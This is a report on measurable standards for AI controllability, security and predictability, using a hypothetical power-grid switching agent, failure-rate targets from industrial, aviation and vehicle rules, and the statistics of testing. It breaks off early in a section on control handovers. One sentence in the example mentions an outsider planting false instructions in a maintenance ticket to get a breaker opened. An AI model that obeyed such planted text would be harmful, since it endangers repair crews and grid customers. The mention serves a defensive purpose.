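# Measurable standards for controllability, security and predictability before AI is used in high-stakes settings

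## What makes a standard for AI measurable

Governments, standards bodies and companies increasingly expect an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be controllable, secure and predictable before they trust it with high-stakes work. Laws and policies usually state this expectation in general terms, so checking whether a system meets it requires deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what result is good enough. Older branches of engineering have made such decisions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of IEC 61508, a standard used in the process industry, which ties the target probability of a dangerous failure to the harm that the failure would do. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, published by the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, describes procurement departments that compare AI products on "little more than marketing prose" because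 the field has no widely agreed way to measure their quality.

### Three properties and an example

Controllability is the degree to which a human or other external agent can observe an AI system's state, intervene in its operation, take control of it and stop it. Security is how well an AI system, its model and its surroundings resist deliberate manipulation, theft or misuse. Predictability is how well people can foresee a system's successes, failures and actions before it acts. A use is high-stakes when an error can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty or rights, or the failure of an essential service.

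A hypothetical AI agent schedules switching on a regional power grid. Switching means opening and closing circuit breakers to take a line out of service for repair or to route power around a fault. The agent reads measurements from the substations, calculates how power would flow after each step, and sends its orders to the grid's control system while one engineer in the control room watches. A wrong order could black out a hospital or put voltage on a line that a repair crew is touching.

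Controllability here means that the engineer can see where the agent is in a switching sequence, stop it partway and finish the job by hand. Security includes preventing an outsider from getting a breaker opened by planting false instructions in a maintenance ticket. Predictability means that the grid company knows in advance which kinds of switching plan the agent gets wrong and how reliable its stated confidence is.

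An agent could do well on one property and badly on another. An agent that fails every time two lines are out at once is unreliable in that situation but quite predictable, so the company can avoid using it in such cases. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability for this reason.

### The model, the system and its operating conditions

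An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools in pursuit of a goal, with limited human supervision. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a joint vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines an agent more broadly as any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This definition arguably includes a thermostat.

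The model is only one component of an agent. In the grid example, it might be a large language model that proposes the next step. The system around it includes the software that feeds it measurements, the permissions on its tools, the interlocks that block an impossible order, and the screen in the control room. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) also includes the human operators and the organisation's procedures in the larger system, and notes that an AI component that only estimates the probability of equipment failure has a limited direct effect. If the same component is connected to the breakers, an error has very different consequences, even though the model is identical.

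A model's test results apply only partly to the system that uses it. Yet according to ITU, where metrics exist for products such as a claims-handling chatbot or drone landing software, they usually measure low-level abilities of the model. Agents are harder to assess because how they reach a result also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring an agent's behavior throughout a task, because an agent may reach a correct answer after making unsafe tool calls, and one that cannot finish may still behave safely by abstaining or passing the problem to a human.

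Test results also depend on the conditions of the test. The operational design domain, a term from automated driving, is the set of conditions that engineers design a system for and a responsible body approves it for. For the grid agent, this could be planned maintenance with all main lines in service and no storm warning in force. Good test results under those conditions are weak evidence of how the agent would perform in a storm.

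### Where institutions draw the boundaries differently

Institutions that write about AI safety have not agreed on the definitions above. The chip designer Arm, for example, treats security separately but uses "controllability" to cover both reliability (preventing failures) and predictability (outcomes that match intentions). Arm explicitly does not use the word in its ordinary sense, the ability to control and contain a system.

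ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines controllability differently, rating it by how likely a driver is to avert harm by reacting in time. Shinde, Hajieghrary, Kenner and colleagues (2026) object in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that this assumes an attentive driver, which a highly automated truck does not have. The group, which includes staff of the truck-automation company Torc Robotics, would replace the driver's reaction with the vehicle's own fallback capability and other road users' ability to anticipate what it will do. This makes predictability part of controllability, as at Arm, but here other road users do the predicting. For medical devices, a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the regulatory-affairs professional society RAPS, divides controllability into direct control, supervisory control, and no control, where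 the user cannot intervene in time.

The boundary between security and robustness, a system's ability to keep performing when its inputs or surroundings vary, is equally unsettled. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, lists both random noise and adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to cause an error) under robustness, which it places under reliability. If an assessor reports a single robustness figure, it can hide a vulnerability to attack, because a system that tolerates a great deal of random noise may still fail against the first competent attacker who looks for its weakest spot.

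ISO and IEC documents also disagree with one another about how robustness relates to reliability. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found that a 2020 report and a 2021 draft include reliability in robustness, whereas a 2022 draft quality model makes robustness a component of reliability. In a standard on neural networks, ISO/IEC (2023) cites the published version of that quality model, again with robustness as a component of reliability.

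The definition of predictability varies the most. ISO/IEC's vocabulary lists it separately from reliability and controllability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes it one of four components of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the term covers everything from the outcome of a single user's query to the future direction of the whole field. Only the narrower meanings are useful to someone who has to approve one system for one job. A certificate of "controllability" or "predictability" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition behind it.

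### The six parts of a measurable criterion

A measurable criterion is a defined quantity with a test procedure and a pass mark, the value that the quantity must reach before anyone may use the system. Whether the criterion has any effect in practice also depends on how much statistical confidence it requires, who carries out the test, and what happens if the system fails. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2025) uses three broader categories: requirements for the object under assessment, methods of assessment, and rules for the assessment scheme and the bodies that run it.

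Suppose a regulator writes that the grid agent "shall be appropriately robust". No test result could show a breach, since the developer and the regulator may each decide what is appropriate. Compare a requirement with invented figures:

> The agent shall stop issuing switching orders within two seconds of a stop command from the control room. A laboratory independent of the developer and the grid company shall run 3,000 simulated switching sequences, drawn at random from the agent's operational design domain, and give a stop command at a random moment in each. The agent passes if the results show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses the two-second limit in fewer than one sequence in 1,000. Until it passes, it may only propose orders for the engineer to carry out.

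The quantity measured is the share of sequences in which the agent exceeds the two-second limit, and the pass mark is at most one in 1,000. To meet it with 95 per cent confidence in 3,000 runs, the agent must have no misses. Confidence needs its own entry because a short test can make the system look more reliable than it is. An agent that misses the limit 3 per cent of the time would still complete 100 trials without a miss about once in twenty attempts.

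The details of a test procedure matter as much as the resulting number. A laboratory that tested the stop command only while the agent was idle would get an excellent result, but that result would not show whether the agent can be stopped while working. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that rankings of agents, and decisions to deploy them, vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the runtime, the judge and how evaluators hold out test data. Independent evaluation guards against developers making these choices in their own favour.

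*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also places setting acceptance criteria before assessing risk. Someone who picks the pass mark after seeing the results can always pick one that the system has reached. The paper observes that developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. A separate criterion is still needed to judge whether the model with those safeguards is safe enough for a particular use.

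Some machines that move on their own already have measurable safety requirements. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2022), the two organisations' joint committee for information technology, presented a table of minimum performance levels for the safety functions of such machines in commercial premises. The levels come from ISO 13849-1, a machine-safety standard that sets bands for the permitted probability of a dangerous failure per hour, labelled a to e, with e the strictest. A machine needs level b for its stopping function if it weighs at most 20 kilograms, is at most 50 centimetres tall and moves at no more than 3 kilometres an hour; any other machine needs level d. Both kinds need level d for detecting drop-offs such as stairs. These levels grade the control equipment that performs the safety function, but don't measure how well a learned model chooses its actions the rest of the time.

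### Performance standards and process standards

The machine table is a simple example of a performance standard, which specifies a result. A process standard specifies what an organisation must do, such as keep a record of risks, test before release or name a responsible manager. A company can follow every step of a process standard and still release a grid agent that ignores the stop command one time in fifty, as long as it properly records that failure.

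Most general guidance on AI is about process. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University collected 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents and condensed them to 258. Even so, the paper reports a large gap between abstract recommendations and what organisations put into practice, which it attributes partly to a lack of implementation detail and a one-size-fits-all approach.

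There is a good reason for standards to specify process rather than performance thresholds. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* argues that a standard for AI in general cannot contain thresholds that make sense in every sector, because the tolerable error rate depends on what the larger system does with the output. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) adds that scientists have no general consensus on acceptable thresholds and error rates, and that existing international standards on software testing and machine-learning evaluation also favour procedure over acceptable performance levels.

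This is a strong argument against setting one number for all AI, but a weak one against setting a number for a single, well-described use. An error rate can be set for the grid agent's stop command without knowing the right one for a chatbot. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* proposes that general standards supply the methods, and that a profile for one sector, such as clinical decision support, add the metrics, operating conditions and thresholds.

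Some documents standardise only the measurement. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) devotes one layer to assessment procedures, and cites a draft ITU recommendation on voice chatbots whose metrics include a "Fairness Score" and a "Bias Index". A shared metric lets a buyer compare two products, but someone must still decide which score is good enough.

### What force a document has

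A law binds those it applies to, and an authority or court can enforce it. Technology laws often state the aim and leave the technical detail to standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The European Union's harmonised standards fall between the two. These are European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. The EU AI Act relies mainly on harmonised standards. A company may show compliance in another way, but *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* stresses that it remains fully responsible for meeting the law in either case.

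ISO and IEC publish technical specifications, which rank below full international standards, for subjects that are still developing or that lack the agreement a full standard needs. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is a technical specification and describes itself as primarily guidance. Governments also publish voluntary guidance. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks organisations to document any risk or trustworthiness characteristic that they will not or cannot measure. This is sensible, but an organisation could comply without measuring anything.

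A company can drop its own policy unless a contract or a regulator makes it binding. Joint promises by several companies are initially much the same. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed voluntary commitments on controls and audits with the US president. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter cautions that such promises can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

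An executive order issued the same day directs US federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter, the new term for now has the same meaning in US law as the old one, and the order places no duties on private parties. "SI" in a federal document from late 2026 therefore does not imply any particular level of capability.

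### Four questions for any document

Legal force and measurability are independent of each other. A binding law may contain no number, and a company's private policy may contain a very exact one. Four questions bring out both:

1. Is there a defined quantity?
2. Is there a test procedure?
3. Is there a pass mark?
4. Is there an obligation to meet it before use?

The second question covers who does the testing, the third covers the required confidence, and the fourth covers the consequence of failure. For the hypothetical stop requirement, the first three answers are yes whichever document it appears in, but the fourth depends on who issued it. If the requirement were a condition of the grid company's operating licence, an agent that failed it could not be used to control the breakers, whereas a requirement in the developer's own policy would apply only until the developer changed it.

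## Failure-rate targets and the testing needed to prove them

The pass mark for the grid agent's stop command, one missed stop in 1,000, is an invented figure. Engineers in the process industry, aviation and road transport have real targets, some of them far stricter. The evidence needed to prove that a system meets a target grows in proportion to the target's strictness, and no test programme could supply enough evidence for the strictest targets.

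### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 applies to electrical and electronic systems, including their software, that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel rises too high. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes what a safety function must do from the probability that it will do it satisfactorily. IEC 61508 grades that probability in four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Engineers choose the level based on a risk assessment.

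The standard has two scales. PR electronics, a manufacturer of industrial electronics, puts the boundary between them at one demand a year. If a function has to act less often than that, its level depends on the average probability that it fails when called on. If it acts more often or runs continuously, it depends on the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
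|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to <10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to <10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to <10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to <10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to <10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to <10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to <10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to <10⁻⁵ |

*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, also expresses the per-demand levels as reductions in risk. A SIL 3 function makes the accident it guards against more than 1,000 and up to 10,000 times rarer.

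Secondary sources often get these bands wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, for instance, gives SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵. That is ten times stricter than the standard's SIL 4 limit per demand, while as an hourly rate it is the limit for SIL 1, the weakest level.

For hardware, engineers can calculate which SIL band a function falls in. Suppose a valve develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ of two per million hours, and technicians test it once a year, every T = 8,760 hours. A fault goes undiscovered for half the interval on average, so the probability that the valve is faulty when someone needs it is about λT/2, or 0.0088, which is in the SIL 2 band. Testing the valve twice as often would halve this probability, because each test returns it to working order.

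IEC 61508 uses this kind of calculation only for random hardware failures, such as corrosion or a burnt-out component. Software faults are systematic, meaning that every copy contains the fault from the first day and fails whenever it receives the triggering input. The standard addresses systematic faults by prescribing development and checking techniques, with more of them at higher SILs. Software developed and checked using the SIL 3 techniques therefore has no measured failure rate of its own.

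### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Airworthiness rules in the United States and Europe require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) interprets this as an average probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure is based on past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per ten million hours from all systems together. They then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each. The target applies to a single condition, such as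 the total loss of flight control, and an aeroplane that barely met it for all 100 would have a combined rate a hundred times higher.

A separate rule prohibits any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. Aviation, like IEC 61508, makes an exception for software. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, sets development and verification objectives instead of failure rates, and these objectives become more demanding as the consequences of a fault get worse.

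### Rates for automated driving

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. The manufacturer must show that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk, defined as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations within the same operational design domain. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria. A footnote in the technical annex gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is no riskier than comparable transport.

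Since 2022, this scheme has also limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type in the Union each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows unlimited numbers, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed. In exchange, it adds technical requirements and test scenarios for that use.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted worldwide rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. A parallel text, a global technical regulation, is for the parties to a different agreement, including the United States. Each of those parties should start a process to bring all or part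 of the text into its own rules, but may decline to adopt it after completing that process, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official of the UN working party who expects it to take effect on time.

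The UNECE regulation on automated driving systems requires them to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. To show this, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, meet credibility criteria for its tests, and submit a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The manufacturer must also monitor the vehicles in service. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that vehicles must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data.

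The regulation does not quantify how safe a competent and careful driver is. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note, contrasts the safety-case approach with a single performance metric that has a fixed threshold. The session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the drafters left the figure out deliberately. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

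Under an amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would be left to explain how it determines and applies the comparison, and no approach would be presumed better than another. The guidance was still a draft in spring 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives September as the date for a revised version.

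This freedom matters because the target rate depends on which human driver is used for comparison. Average accident rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a competent and careful driver must have a lower rate than average. Two manufacturers could use different reference drivers, reach different target rates and both claim compliance.

### Why a learned component cannot simply have a level

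A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve or breaker, so a language model can't be rated SIL 2 by itself. The calculation behind a SIL also doesn't apply to a trained model, because it relies on periodic tests, such as an annual test that returns a worn valve to working order. A trained model doesn't wear out, so a test that finds nothing wrong leaves all its undiscovered faults in place.

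The techniques for systematic faults don't work well for machine learning either. They assume that engineers can write down what the software should do and trace each requirement to a piece of code. Developers use machine learning largely where nobody can write such a specification, for example to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. A model's failure rate also depends on its inputs, so no single rate holds for every installation. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 Part 3 mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above.

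ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469 (2024), *Functional safety and AI systems*, classifies AI by its technology and by how a system uses it. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and find methods to achieve them. For Class III, no such set of methods is known. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety function. At level B, engineers use it only to develop the function. At level C, it is outside the function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it has no effect on the function.

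ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned a three-part successor, TS 22440, to turn its ideas into requirements, guidance and examples of application. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements ISO 26262 with a safety lifecycle for AI components, from safety requirements and training data to an argument that the result is safe. It leaves the developer to set acceptable error rates.

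EASA published its first detailed proposal for AI in aviation in November 2025. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It builds on learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence about the data, the training process and how well the model generalises. Like DO-178C, this approach bases assurance on the development process. The target of one failure per billion hours still applies to the aircraft systems that would contain a model.

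Many designers keep the learned component out of the safety function. The grid company could rely on its conventional-logic interlocks to block any order that would energise a line under repair. The agent then falls under usage level C and needs no SIL, though it still affects how often the interlock has to act. If the agent issues a dangerous order once in 1,000 sequences and handles 20 sequences a day, the interlock has to act about seven times a year, which puts it on the per-hour scale. If the interlock instead guarded against a human dispatcher who made one such mistake in a decade, it would be on the per-demand scale.

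### How many trials a claim needs

If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the probability that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, because any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

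Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

> *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is why the grid example used that number of runs. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the test rules allow one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7 at 95 per cent confidence, so the laboratory could accept one missed stop if it ran about 4,750 sequences.

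The 3,000-run test protects the grid company from a bad agent better than it protects the developer from bad luck. An agent that misses one stop in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still fail it about 26 per cent of the time. To pass 95 per cent of the time, an agent would need to miss only about one stop in 60,000. Allowing retries weakens the grid company's protection. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time and is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts, so a sound procedure has to count every attempt.

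The same rule works for miles and hours. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free evidence | Time for 100 units running non-stop |
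|---|---|---|
| No more deaths than US drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles | 12.5 years at 25 mph |
| EU indicative figure (10⁻⁷ deaths per hour) | 30 million hours | 34 years |
| SIL 4, continuous operation (10⁻⁸ per hour) | 300 million hours | 340 years |
| Aviation target (10⁻⁹ per hour) | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

At 25 miles an hour, the US rate is 2.7 deaths per ten million hours, so the European figure is nearly three times as strict. These distances are minimums because they assume no deaths. To estimate a fatality rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, a fleet has to record about 96 deaths, because the relative error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the US rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

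The stop test is practical for the grid agent. If a simulated sequence lasts five minutes, 3,000 of them take 250 hours, and a laboratory can run many at once. The company would probably also want a limit on wrong orders that cause a blackout. At 20 sequences a day, a limit of one such order per century means one in 730,000 sequences. Showing that the agent meets this limit takes 2.2 million sequences without such an order, or 300 years of live operation. A cluster of computers could simulate that many, but the result would then depend on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator omits a relay fault that occurs once in 100,000 sequences on the real grid, no number of simulated runs will show how the agent handles it.

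### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Two papers from 1993 made this case for safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that statistical methods cannot establish failure rates near 10⁻⁹ per hour. Direct testing takes far too long, as the table shows, and running many copies in parallel doesn't shorten it enough.

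Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first is to use reliability-growth models, which track how failures become rarer as programmers find and fix faults, then project the trend forward. But each remaining fault takes longer to find than the last, so collecting enough data to project a very low failure rate takes as long as direct testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote on their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they will very rarely fail together. But Butler and Finelli argued that independence is also a claim about very rare events, so checking it takes as much testing as checking the original target.

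An experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986) had already cast doubt on the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 such versions on a million test cases each. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, partly because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini examine how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. Suppose an assessor initially considers every failure rate equally likely, and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it runs another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the assessor should therefore expect a 50% chance of another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion.

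An assessor who starts with a strong belief in the system can finish with much higher confidence, but nearly all of it comes from that initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini examined what might justify such a belief, including good development practice, experience with similar products and formal proof. They found these useful, but none was strong enough to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

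This argument applies only to extreme targets. Ordinary testing can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 tasks, and many uses of AI need nothing stricter, particularly when a conventional safeguard backs up the model.

### Other evidence besides more trials

Prior evidence can shorten a test considerably if it is sound. Suppose that the grid agent's stop command runs through a simple circuit, and that engineers who have analysed it are 90 per cent sure it essentially never fails. They give the remaining 10 per cent to a design mistake that would make it miss one stop in 1,000. After *n* clean trials, the probability of the mistake is

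> 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This drops below 5 per cent after about 750 trials, a quarter of the original number. The reduction depends on the engineers' starting figure of 90 per cent. An independent assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs about 2,900 trials, almost as many as with no prior evidence. The engineers therefore have to defend their figure, but nobody has a reliable method for turning evidence of a well-run development process into a probability.

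A laboratory can also concentrate on hard cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends accelerated testing, in which evaluators deliberately add tool faults, corrupted inputs or bad weather, because random testing may rarely reach the conditions that account for most of the risk. If every blackout-causing order came from the most difficult 1 per cent of sequences, the grid company would need about 22,000 clean trials of those sequences instead of 2.2 million of all kinds. But it would first have to show that the other 99 per cent are harmless, which also means ruling out rare events.

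When two parts of a system fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate failure rates. If the agent gives a dangerous order once in 1,000 sequences and the interlock fails to block one such order in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million, and a few thousand trials of each part can support that figure. If 5 per cent of the agent's dangerous orders came from a corrupted network map that also misled the interlock, the combined rate would be about one in 20,000. Two language models checking each other are a weaker safeguard than a model behind conventional logic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave a combined rate that was too low.

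Another answer is to start small and expand as the record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out the mathematics in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety based on Past Safe Operation*. An operator can be reasonably confident that a short first phase will pass without an accident, because exposure is low, and each accident-free phase supports confidence in a longer one. The grid agent might begin by proposing orders for the engineer to carry out, then switch lines that serve no hospital, and later work on the whole network.

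The European limit of 1,500 registrations a year has a similar effect. If a manufacturer registered the maximum at the start of each year and each vehicle ran for 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would pass 30 million hours early in its fourth year, which is enough to check the indicative fatality figure.

Staged use raises an ethical problem because the public bears part of the risk of the test. A fleet with exactly the permitted fatality rate will have, on average, three fatalities in the time it takes to gather the evidence for a clean pass.

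### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the largest published record. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians.

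This distance is enough for such a result because injuries are much more common than deaths. If human drivers have a serious-injury crash every five million miles, a fleet that drives 15 million miles without one has shown that it is at least as good. The human figures have to match the fleet's roads and correct for minor crashes that people never report, but these problems are too small to account for all of the reported difference.

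Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. At the fatality rate RAND used for human drivers, that distance would produce about 1.4 deaths on average, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-four chance of recording none. A record of no deaths would therefore have proved little, and a Waymo has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The assessor should define beforehand whether such a crash counts as a failure. Human fatality rates include crashes regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison has to include this one.

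Good averages can also hide an unusual failure. Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, reported fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a collision, and the company had little chance of seeing this combination of events in a million miles.

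### Dependent trials and model updates

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials with an unchanging failure rate. AI tests often break both assumptions.

Suppose the laboratory builds its 3,000 grid sequences from 100 network states, with 30 small variations of each. An agent that handles one variation correctly will probably handle the other 29 as well. If *n* trials come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 sequences are equivalent to about 194 independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. If the variations made no difference to the result (ρ = 1), the effective number would be 100 and the bound would be 3 per cent.

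Road data also show that a count of incidents means very little without the distance driven or number of tasks performed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reanalysed 479 disengagements, in which a test car left autonomous mode, from four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most disengagements (224) but the lowest rate (0.083 per 1,000 miles) because it had driven the furthest. Zoox had only 58 disengagements but a rate of 0.593 per 1,000 miles.

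The researchers then looked for improvement over time. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. That error assumes disengagements are independent events, but Waymo's monthly counts varied twice as much as independent events would. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, too large to distinguish the decline from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed clear improvement. The researchers note that disengagements are only a rough proxy for danger, since they miss hazardous behaviour when nobody takes over.

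A more basic difficulty is that each model update strictly resets *n* to zero, because the earlier trials tested a system that no longer exists. The grid agent runs 20 sequences a day, so it needs 150 days of live work to complete 3,000. If its supplier updates the model every month, no version completes more than about 600, and the best bound that live data can support is one miss in 200. Changing a prompt or tool can have the same effect.

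Discarding all earlier evidence after an update is usually too strict, since most updates don't change most behaviour. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests treating an update as a repair: record what changed, retest the affected parts, and compare failure rates before and after. This is reasonable for a corrected line of code, but it is much harder to tell which parts of a model are affected by retraining. It is therefore better to repeat an automated test, such as the 3,000 simulated stops, in full for every version.

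Vehicle rules mainly track updates. The European Commission requires an identification number for the software relevant to a driving system's approval, so that an authority can tell which version it approved. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Dutch paper for a UN meeting on AI in vehicles in October 2026. The paper counts avoiding AI-specific test procedures and the re-approval of model updates as an advantage of the existing framework. That is convenient for manufacturers, but it leaves them to decide how much of the old evidence still applies after an update.

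### The four questions

The older schemes set numerical targets but exempt software from them. The newer schemes cover AI, but they either let the manufacturer choose the pass mark or don't have one.

| | Defined quantity? | Test procedure? | Pass mark? | Obligation before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Yes: dangerous failures per demand or per hour | Calculation for hardware; prescribed techniques for software | Yes, for each level | Only where a law, licence or contract requires it |
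| Aviation rules | Yes: catastrophic failures per flight hour | Safety analysis; process objectives for software | Yes: below 10⁻⁹ for each failure condition | Yes |
| EU 2022/1426 | Partly: fatalities per hour, as a suggestion | Yes: scenario tests, audits and document review | The manufacturer proposes it | Yes |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | No: comparison with a competent and careful driver | Partly: audit of the safety case and test evidence | No number | Yes, in countries that apply it, from January 2027 if it takes effect |
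| TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No common quantity | Methods and lifecycle steps | No | No |

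## Handing control from an AI system to a human

Suppose the grid agent meets a fault it can't handle after opening three of the seven breakers in a sequence. The engineer has to find out which three are open, decide whether to continue or reverse the sequence, and give the next command manually. The handover works only if the agent releases control in a state the engineer can understand and the engineer acts in time. ISO and IEC's technical specification on controllability, TS 8200, deals mainly with the system's part in the handover, while the car industry has tried to quantify the human's part.

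### ISO/IEC TS 8200

Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and carry out the controller's instructions. A controller is any authorised human or other external agent, so a handover to other software also counts as a control transfer.

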